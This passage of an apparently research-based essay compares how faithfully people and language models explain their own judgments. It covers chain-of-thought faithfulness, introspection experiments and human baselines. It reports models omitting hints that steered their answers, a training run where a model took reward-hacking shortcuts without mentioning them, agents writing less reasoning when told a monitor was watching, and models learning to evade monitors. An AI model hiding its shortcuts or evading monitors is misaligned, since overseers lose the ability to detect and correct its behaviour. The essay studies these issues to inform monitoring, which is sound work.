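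| Insert an error | Write that the product is 100 and let the model continue | If the model answers 100, it is relying on the text |
| Reword it | Write "times" in place of "×" | If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried hidden information |
| Replace it | Put dots in place of all the reasoning | If the dots help, the model benefits from extra computation whatever the text says |

The model they tested, which is now very old, relied on its reasoning much more for some questions than for others. Reasoning changed fewer than 10% of its answers to grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of its answers to algebra problems. It raised the model's algebra score from 28% to 43%, while the score on the easier set of science questions was 96% with or without it. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering directly on any of the tasks.

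If a model is more accurate when it writes text before answering, that is a reason to think that at least some of the text contributed to the answer. When thinking aloud changes a person's accuracy, by contrast, researchers worry that the record no longer describes how the person normally works.

If a model keeps its original answer after someone inserts an error into its written reasoning, the test doesn't show why. The answer may not depend on the reasoning, or the model may have corrected the error. Even if the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can omit a hint that influenced the answer.

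### When the model settles on its answer

Cutting the reasoning short shows when a model can answer without the remaining steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same point in models' internal activity. They tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they used this activity to estimate the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and treated the model as committed to that answer if the estimate was above 30%. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

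Suppose a model writes ten steps, becomes committed to an answer at step 4 and first writes it at step 9. The two measures agree on steps 1 to 3, when the model has neither committed to an answer nor written one, and on steps 9 and 10, when it has done both. They therefore agree on 5 of 10 steps, or 50%. Agreement in the study averaged 61.9%, and ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems to 91.6% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model on a set of questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

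Li and colleagues recorded roughly 168,000 mismatches, and 58% of them were steps during which the estimated probability hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated", but they use the word only for this pattern of timing. It does not imply that the text is false, although it does when applied to people who defend a choice they never made. A model might be writing out a correct proof of an answer it has already found.

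When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Much of this text therefore probably had little effect on the final answer. The 61.9% figure is less reliable, because the researchers counted the text as having reached the answer as soon as the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the model mentioned it only as one possibility. Some mismatches may therefore reflect this way of counting rather than a model that had settled on an answer early.

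Reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most where the two measures agreed least, which would be surprising if none of the chain of thought affected the answer. Perhaps the early steps produce the improvement and the model then keeps writing. A reader would have trouble telling where the useful steps end, and the problem may grow as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

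### When putting thoughts into words does harm

People sometimes do worse when they have to put their thoughts into words. In a classic experiment, people who described a face were then less able to recognize it. Ericsson (2002) replied that such experiments do not count against thinking aloud, because the experimenters tell people what to describe instead of letting them say whatever comes to mind.

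In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain of thought also harms models' performance on six tasks where verbal thinking makes people less accurate or slower to learn. The table gives GPT-4o's results as the percentage correct, except for the third task, where it gives the average number of passes the model needed to learn a list.

| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
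|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a pattern learned from examples | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognize a face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that follow a rule with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spot a contradiction between two statements | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge the water level at which two tilted cups would spill together | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features | 80% | 87% |

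Reasoning made GPT-4o worse at the first three tasks, as it does people, but not at the other three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first three involve patterns or details that are hard to put into words, which would hinder both people and models. On the other three, people and models face different limits. The people in the original contradiction study had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. People can imagine tilting a cup, which a model probably cannot do. People also had to remember the apartments' features, while the models could refer to the full list.

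These are early results, and developers have since replaced all the models tested, so new tests are needed to find out whether current models have the same weaknesses. GPT-4o was also an extreme case on the letter strings. Reasoning lowered most other models' scores by 2 to 9 points and made no significant difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, so some of it could come from other differences between the two models.

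The task with exceptions shows most clearly how reasoning can do harm. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles and was told the right answer after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got all ten right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight right after 15 passes, even though the correct labels were all in the conversation. Liu and colleagues think reasoning drew it towards the general rule, much as people look for simple rules when they have to explain what they see. When they explicitly told models to match the licence plates, reasoning no longer made the results worse.

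## Where the analogy between people and models holds and fails

In all seven cases, researchers had some evidence about a judgment besides what the person or model said about it. The table compares the results.

| Cue | When the explanation came | People | Models | Outside observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a row | People: after choosing. Models: before or with the choice | No shopper mentioned position, and almost all denied that it mattered | Models often gave a true reason that did not reveal the effect of order | No |
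| Arbitrary number | People: after estimating. Models: few explanations studied, if any | 79% said the number had no effect on them, though their estimates were higher than the control group's | Anchors moved answers by 16% of the scale on average | No |
| Hint at the answer | People: after answering. Models: before answering | Slightly less than a third credited Maier's moving cord | In two studies, reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% to 90% of switched answers, depending on the model | No |
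| Qualities of an applicant | People: after rating. Models: before deciding | Reports were accurate about intelligence (.94) but not about liking (−.31) | Models rarely cited race or gender, but often cited larger influences, such as living near the job | People: yes, and observers did about as well. Models: no |
| Swapped choice | After choosing | People noticed 13% of swaps at the time | Nine of 15 models almost never accepted a false statement of their choice | No |
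| Weights of listed attributes | People: after 100 choices. Models: apart from any choice | Reports correlated with the recovered weights at 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.54, rising to about 0.75 after training on reports | People: yes, and observers did worse. Models: yes, with mixed results |
| Steps in solving a problem | People: during the task. Models: before or after answering | People sorted cards as they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials | Written steps affected algebra answers much more than easy science answers | No |

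Both people and models tend to name causes that sound like reasons, such as an applicant's credentials or a short commute, and leave out causes that don't, such as an item's position in a row. Explanations are also more accurate when the relevant factors are explicit, as when people choosing a home had all nine attributes in front of them.

The table doesn't show how accurate people or models are on average, because researchers did not pick the cases at random. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the search for hidden biases in models discarded any factor that a model often mentioned.

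"Plausible" can also mean either likely to affect a judgment or acceptable as a reason for it. An item's position seems unlikely to affect a judgment of quality, so people may never think of it. An applicant's race seems quite likely to affect a hiring decision, but it is an unacceptable reason, and a model may leave it out because training discourages mentioning it. Plausibility explains only some of the omissions, though, because the models in *Lie to Me* often left out a professor's opinion, which is both a likely influence and an acceptable reason.

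### Reasons learned from people

Language models learn to write from text by people, including many explanations of why somebody did something. A model asked why it preferred a candidate can therefore give the kind of reason a person would give, regardless of what led to its choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes such text as "a playbook for acting like introspective agents". Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, an explanation it probably learned from such text.

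According to the plausible-cause account, people also take many of their explanations from their culture, so borrowing does not by itself distinguish models from people. But people borrow from others whose minds work much like their own. "I snapped at him because I was tired" is useful to learn because it is often true of the person who says it. People who add 36 and 59 on paper usually do carry the one, but the model had added the numbers in another way.

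Because models imitate human writing, the similarities in the table are also weaker evidence of a shared cause. People seldom write that they chose something because it came last in a row, so a model has few such explanations to learn from. If that is why models fail to mention position, their failure would be little evidence of whether they and people have the same difficulty observing their own judgments.

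A model can describe itself accurately just by repeating what it learned in training, as it may do when it calls itself a transformer-based language model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore requires an introspective report to depend on the state it describes, so that if the state had been different, the report would have been too.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect changes to their internal activity. Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern representing "all caps". Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named injected concepts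 about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, one Qwen and one Llama. They injected the concepts at various layers and counted only coherent answers.

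| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of detecting an injection at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of naming the right concept at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly identify the concept, their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

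Lederman and Mahowald think even the right guesses didn't come from introspection. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, so the model may say the right word without having recognized the concept. When they stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Right guesses also came later in the response, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong ones.

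They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, since the model detects something unusual and then confabulates what it was. The comparison fits the confabulating better than the detecting, because Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers noticed nothing unusual about their choice. These models also got the content wrong, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people do know.

"Apple" is also an odd guess at a plausible cause. Qwen gives it a 97% probability when told only to "Name a word", so it may be more of a default answer than a theory about what the researchers had done. The choice blindness experiments offer a closer human parallel. Some people detected a real change but misidentified it, sensing that the picture on the screen was wrong and supposing that they had pressed the wrong key.

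These experiments concern a disturbance that models would not meet in ordinary use. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that models may know some things about themselves, such as their preferences, through another mechanism. So the accurate reports of attribute weights could have a different source from the guesses about injected concepts.

### Whether the explanation helped to cause the judgment

A shopper who explains why she chose a pair of stockings has already chosen them. Her explanation may describe thoughts that led to the choice, but giving it cannot have caused the choice. A language model's chain of thought, by contrast, comes before its answer and can change it.

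An ordinary model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing anything down. If a problem needs more steps, the model may have to write down an intermediate result, which it can then use to work out the next word. People do much the same when they multiply long numbers on paper.

Both people and models can give reasons before or after a judgment, and the timing matters here. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one after it had already answered, just as the shopper explained a choice already made. People who fixed their criteria for a police chief in advance, however, seem to have stated reasons that shaped the decision.

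A chain of thought is therefore more like working on paper, thinking aloud or committing to criteria than like answering "why did you choose that?" The shop studies are a better match for the explanations models give when a user questions them afterwards.

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer and still omit a hint that steered it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. That is a good reason to read the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning causes the answer, just as a thermometer gives information about a fever without causing it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring models' reasoning but warns that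 this is imperfect and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful.

### Pressure on what the explanation contains

Training can affect a model's explanations directly. Developers often score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scorer can see the model's reasoning and marks down attempts that mention a shortcut, the model can score better by not taking the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it.

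Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example of the second outcome. Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty on reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) had also applied to the written reasoning.

| Measure | Change over the training run |
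|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model mentioned shortcuts much less in its reasoning, although it seems to have taken more of them. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

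The 61% figure measures a fall in wording, and the number of openly mentioned hacks probably fell much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. The model would have not mentioned 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the later 126, so openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The rest of the fall in wording might come from shorter mentions, or from the model no longer discussing shortcuts it went on to reject.

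People also face pressure over what they say about their judgments. The shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking silly, and employers have obvious reasons not to say that an applicant's sex influenced them. But someone who hides something out of embarrassment usually knows what it is and may admit it later, as many people did once researchers revealed the swapped photographs.

Training is different because it changes the system that produces the explanation. It may make the model less likely to mention shortcuts without the model representing anything as a secret. If so, promising the model privacy would not restore the missing explanation. Upbringing might be a closer human equivalent, since children learn which reasons adults will accept, but researchers cannot raise the same child in two different ways and compare the results.

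Models also respond to being watched, which looks more like a human concern for reputation. OpenAI found that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In another test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Information about an audience can therefore affect the text, but these results do not show that the model feels embarrassed or cares what the audience thinks.

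Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models when their reasoning was informative about their output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that earlier training had taught to get past a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

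However, this reward does not directly require a model to disclose a hint. If a professor's suggestion leads a model to choose B, a one-sided argument for B is highly informative about the answer even if it never mentions the professor. Bakker and Anwar also found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, but relevant reasoning can still be biased.

### Models that need to write less

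People also stop putting steps into words as practice makes a skill automatic. Something similar is happening to language models, but quickly and in many skills at once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student strong in competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

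OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out the steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of this stage, so developers may increase unwritten reasoning without trying to.

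Changes to a model's design can have the same effect. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can take more steps in a row before writing anything, so it has less need to store intermediate results in the text.

The questions in Anthropic's 2025 hint experiments were already too easy to require written reasoning, and models can now do many more tasks without it. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything may still write out its working, but a reader can no longer assume that it needed to.

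Models have also gained some control over what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little such control. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

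The trend is uneven across companies. Cheng pointed out in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its chain of thought than any of the current models at the time. Nobody had noticed this when the model came out because the test did not exist yet.

OpenAI describes unwritten reasoning and control over the text as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes from both that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

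The table's findings about models therefore go out of date faster than its findings about people. Maier's finding from 1931 may still describe how people solve the two-cord problem. A 2025 measurement of how often models acknowledge hints describes models that companies have since replaced, and the newer models may explain themselves better or worse.

### Looking inside

Researchers studying people have to rely mostly on behaviour, along with indirect signs such as pupil size or electrical activity in the brain. With a language model, they can rerun the same decision, record the internal activity behind it, and change that activity to see what happens.

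In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey ran something like a choice blindness experiment on a language model. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

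The written conversation was the same in both versions, so rereading it cannot explain the difference. The model must have drawn on its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant to say "bread". This kind of self-knowledge can also be wrong, because the intention came from the experimenter. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and some other models showed it more weakly.

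Altering a model's activity can have side effects that make the results hard to interpret. Lederman and Mahowald found that at one setting where Qwen often detected injected thoughts, the injection also led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Its apparent self-knowledge at those layers may only have been a tendency to say yes to such questions.

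At some other layers, Qwen reported injections into its own activity more often than it said yes to any control question, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still believe it can detect them. But they changed their minds about what the test with another model showed after deciding that their first analysis was incomplete. Even with full access to a model's activity, researchers still need control groups and can disagree about them.

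A model's internal activity can also contain information that is missing from its report. When the two models denied detecting an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection. Later layers then suppressed the "yes". Another team found that information identifying the injected concept can remain in a model's internal memory after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model may still be unable to use that information in a report. The pupil measurements in the choice blindness experiments raised the same problem.

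## Whether people are a fair baseline for models

A human baseline is the rate at which people, tested in a comparable way, correctly report what influenced them. Researchers can use it to compare models with people. Regulators and users may also want to use it to decide how faithful a model's explanations must be before anyone relies on them.

Even when we know how well a model explains its judgments, we still have to decide how well it needs to. Suppose a careful experiment finds that people and a model each report an influence 40% of the time. The people running a film website might conclude that their recommender explains itself as well as a friend would, which is probably good enough. A court deciding whether to take the same model's advice on bail still needs to know how much harm a wrong explanation could do, who would notice it, and what other evidence there is. A model that scored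 below people could be acceptable if someone can check its decisions another way.

*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, argues that people who think aloud can usually be trusted to say what they are thinking, that models cannot, and that nobody should use chain of thought to ensure safety. The experiments it describes are all on models. Its claim about people is reasonable for thinking aloud, but much less so for explanations people give afterwards. The advice about safety doesn't depend on that claim, because a chain of thought would be no safer to rely on if people were just as unreliable.

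### The case for an equal standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) objects that regulators ask machines for a kind of transparency that people have never provided. A lender judging whether an applicant will repay a loan relies partly on impressions, such as how well dressed they are, and then gives tidier reasons. Judges seem to be about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so part of the judge's reasoning escapes review.

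Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to explain their decisions, but by giving the kind of reasons people give rather than describing their inner workings. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, people don't ask what her neurons were doing. An insurer's algorithm could similarly report to a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of her driving had been at night.

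They think the amount of explanation we demand should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. But if AI becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think a stricter standard for it would probably be justified.

The British Psychological Society's digest describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that supports part of this diagnosis. The researchers think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

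Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces this argument to two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. For language models, the evidence does not establish the first premise, because hardly any study has tested people and models in the same way. The second is doubtful even if the first is true, because people and AI may both need to be more transparent, just as two equally unsafe cars may both need better brakes. In the police chief study, participants stopped discriminating when they committed to hiring criteria in advance, which suggests that asking more of people can work.

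An equal standard also requires more of a model's explanation than sensible reasons. The insurer's explanation includes a claim about what would have changed the outcome, which someone can check. If a hint changed a model's answer and the explanation leaves it out, the reader will be wrong about what would have changed the answer.

### One model making many decisions

A single algorithm can decide the cases of millions of people, which might justify a stricter standard. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some officials have as much power, since a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that wide impact only means higher stakes. This is a fair defence of their principle, but in practice it supports holding a widely used model to a stricter standard than one hiring manager.

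Their reply does not cover errors that coincide. Suppose that each of three employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants for some irrelevant reason. If the three reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three reject a good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three use the same model with the same quirk, the chance could be 10%. Using different models may not help much, because five of the seven models in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring task favoured women. So an unmentioned bias can do more harm in a model than in a person, even if their explanations are equally good.

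### Responsibility for the design

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard. One of its examples is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The software that controlled the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. The useful explanation is that the design let one faulty sensor bring down the plane. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would not tell an engineer what to fix.

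Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations based on how the brain works, rather than on a person's intentions, can matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, citing the disorder explains more than citing an intention to insult people. But nobody understands the brain well enough to explain most decisions this way, and nobody can redesign it. Developers can change an algorithm, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should by default make algorithms as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, but they allow exceptions, for instance if transparency would keep a powerful but opaque system from making a breakthrough.

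Their other argument concerns systems whose reasons have no equivalent in ordinary language. An image classifier might recognize a dog by combining pixel colours arithmetically in a way that matches nothing a person would call a belief. It would then have no reasons like Mary's to report. Language models can always produce reasons in words, so for them it matters more whether those reasons are true.

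A 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues complicates the claim that algorithms are easier to inspect than brains. They gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. One tool describes internal activity in words, but its descriptions contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

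Editing the prompt and rerunning the model worked much better and cost roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. So Günther and Kasirzadeh's default does support asking more of models than of people, but mainly by running more experiments on them. It gives less support to requiring a chain of thought to be more complete than a person's explanation.

### Reasons as commitments

Human explanations may also be worth more than their accuracy about the past suggests. Some philosophers hold that a recruiter who says "I rejected him because he lacked experience" both describes her own mind and commits herself to treating a lack of experience as a reason next time, and that colleagues will criticize her if she doesn't. They call this mindshaping. It can lead her to make later decisions for the reason she gave, even if that wasn't why she made the first one.

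In follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, people who chose again tended to pick the face they had mistakenly defended. People who gave reasons for a political opinion that researchers had secretly reversed still leaned towards the new opinion a week later. Taya and colleagues found a weaker shift, which had disappeared after two weeks. The police chief study is more relevant to institutions because it found that a prior commitment changed who got the job.

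But colleagues can only criticize inconsistencies they can see, and they cannot tell from a single decision that a standard changes with the applicant's sex. So the rarity of complaints is weak evidence that people act consistently with their stated reasons.

The mindshaping argument originally contrasted people with separate programs that produce explanations for an opaque model. Such a program can't change the model, so its explanations don't affect what the model does later. But a language model writes both the decision and the explanation, and both stay in the conversation, where they can affect what it writes next.

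A model's earlier answers influence its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that placing a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question, even without an instruction to be consistent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a model's later preference followed its earlier choice about 99% of the time. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident in their initial answers and stuck to them even against contrary evidence.

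A model can keep answering B without applying its stated reason for B to a new case, so consistent answers do not show that it is committed to that reason. It may also change its answer under pressure, as most of the models that Wu tested did when a user simply told them that the other response was better.

A model's stated reason also normally stops influencing its judgments when the conversation ends. The recruiter remembers her reason when she reads the next application, but a model that judges 1,000 applications in separate conversations starts each one without its earlier reasons. A developer could supply those reasons or put fixed criteria in every prompt, but the commitment would then come from the developer, and somebody would have to check that the model kept to it.

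### Whether a model's reasons predict its behaviour

A model's explanation of one answer can help predict its other answers without influencing them. Mayne and colleagues tested how much an explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to new cases that differ from the original in at most two features. Averaged across models, explanations removed 42.8% of the prediction error in cases about diabetes but only 6.0% in moral dilemmas. The model answered each case separately, so its explanations could not affect its later answers, and they helped because they described how it tended to decide.

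Part of the remaining error came from models giving inconsistent answers, which no explanation could have fixed. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed only 77.8% of the error. The model's explanations removed 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the error that remained.

Explanations help human readers too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who saw a model's explanations predicted its answers more accurately and felt more confident, though the measured benefit depended on how the researchers made the new questions. The added confidence is a drawback when the explanation misleads. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims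 that were often false.

A model's general statements about its own behaviour are a poorer guide to what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models reported rates of harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI assistants in general. Training a model on records of its behaviour could improve its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that judge an action wrong when asked as observers, then take that action when they are in the situation themselves.

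Psychologists have studied the same gap between moral judgment and action in people for decades, so we can't assume that people would do better than models. None of these experiments had people explain their own decisions and then decide similar cases. Until someone runs an experiment that does, nobody will know whether mindshaping makes people's reasons predict their later decisions better than a model's reasons predict its own.

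### What the explanation is for

Developers also read models' reasoning to detect misconduct, and the human baseline has little relevance to that use. People seldom volunteer that they are cheating, so an auditor would not accept a monitor just because it caught cheating as often as employees confess to it. The relevant measures are how many cases the monitor misses and how much damage those cases do. Mayne and colleagues warn that their own measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters.

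Amii's advice against using chain of thought for safety is too sweeping, though. A monitor that catches some misconduct is useful if other checks catch more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that reading a model's reasoning is less valuable if the visible answer omits information from that reasoning. A monitor that reads only the answer would presumably do even worse.

Human institutions use other evidence besides people's self-reports. A shop counts the till to find out whether a cashier is stealing. A hospital can compare surgeons' complication rates, and an employer can check whether equally qualified men and women are hired at the same rate. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish performance audits, which test whether a person or system does the work properly, from accreditation, which only checks qualifications. They want performance audits wherever the stakes are high.

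They have less confidence in committees, another common safeguard. Committee members have to justify their views to one another, but a justification can persuade people even if it gives no real reason. In a classic experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies".

They also reject the idea that machines need more scrutiny because nobody can punish them. In their view, sanctions exist to counteract bad incentives, which machines do not have. This argument is less plausible now than it was in 2018, because developers now train models by rewarding high scores. In Google's experiment, such training taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

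To decide whom to trust, one should compare a person whose employer keeps records and checks results with a model whose developer keeps logs, checks results and reruns decisions with the suspected cause removed. If outsiders can read the logs and run these tests, users need not rely much on the model's explanation. If the developer keeps the logs private and nobody runs the tests, users have little besides the explanation to rely on, and a model that reported the causes of its decisions as often as people do would not make up for the missing checks.

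### A matched comparison

A fair description of how models compare with people would need an experiment that treats both alike.

| What to match | How | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task and cue | Give both the same questions and the same cue | A professor's opinion is easier to cite as a reason than an item's position |
| Size of the effect | Give some people and some runs of the model no cue | A cue that changed nothing would count as an omission |
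| Timing | Have both explain after answering, or both report while working | Explaining first can change the answer |
| Access to the materials | Let both reread the question and cue, or neither | People would rely on memory while the model rereads |
| Question | Ask an open question first, then whether the cue had an effect | Direct questions produce more admissions, some of them suggested by the question |
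| Scoring | Use the same judges, without telling them who wrote what | Judges could apply different standards to people and models |
| Observers | Show others the question, cue and answer, and have them guess the cue's effect | Good guesses would look like introspective access |

The timing of a request for an explanation can change the choice as well as the report. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking three models to give a rationale before answering changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices examined. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most conversational models' risky choices more like those of a textbook rational agent, but more than half of the reasoning models barely changed. So researchers should compare a chain of thought with what people say while thinking aloud, not with their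 retrospective reports.

The scoring method also affects the results. *Lie to Me* scored the same explanations with two methods, which put the overall rate of acknowledging hints at 69.7% and 82.6%. Models mention hints far more in their reasoning than in their final responses, so comparing people's final explanations with a model's reasoning could unfairly favor the model.

It also helps to include a cue that has no effect, like Maier's twirling weight. People or models that say this cue influenced them are wrong, and the rate of these false reports shows how much to discount their other reports of influence.

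Running one model 1,000 times is closer to asking one person the same question 1,000 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than to testing 1,000 people. A claim about models in general would need tests of many models.

### How the size of the effect changes the result

In an invented experiment, 1,000 people and 1,000 runs of a model answer a question that has a note beside it recommending option B. Another 1,000 of each answer the same question without the note. All of the people and model runs then explain their answers.

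| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B with the note | 500 | 150 |
| Chose B without the note | 200 | 100 |
| Extra choices of B with the note | 300 | 50 |
| Chose B and reported that the note affected them | 120 | 25 |
| Reports as a share of all who saw the note | 12% | 2.5% |
| Reports as a share of those who saw the note and chose B | 24% | 17% |
| Reports as a share of the extra choices | 40% | 50% |

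The model looks much worse than people on the first percentage and somewhat worse on the second. But the note changed far fewer of the model's answers, so there was less influence to report. Relative to the size of the effect, the model reported the note slightly more often than people did. Mehta's low mention rates are percentages of the first kind.

The example doesn't show that the model is better than people. Allowing for chance in the number of extra choices, the 95% range for the last percentage is about 35% to 46% for people and 32% to 119% for the model. The model's range is wide because its 50 extra choices are a small difference between two large groups. The experimenter should also vary the strength of the note and see whether reports become more common when the note has more effect.

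### Studies that come close

Wu's study of swapped choices tested both people and models, but it gave them different tasks and had no observers.

The experiments on attribute weights may be a better starting point. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested people, and Plunkett and colleagues tested models in much the same way. But the people weighed nine attributes, while the models weighed five. The models in the main experiment had also learned arbitrary weights from training examples, whereas the people used their own preferences. Only the human study included observers who saw every choice.

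Mayne and colleagues used explanations from other models as a kind of observer control. Models' own explanations removed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the prediction error than other models' explanations did. The researchers did not test people, but adding them would be fairly simple, because a person can also judge whether a patient has heart disease, explain the answer, and then judge a patient who differs in one or two features.
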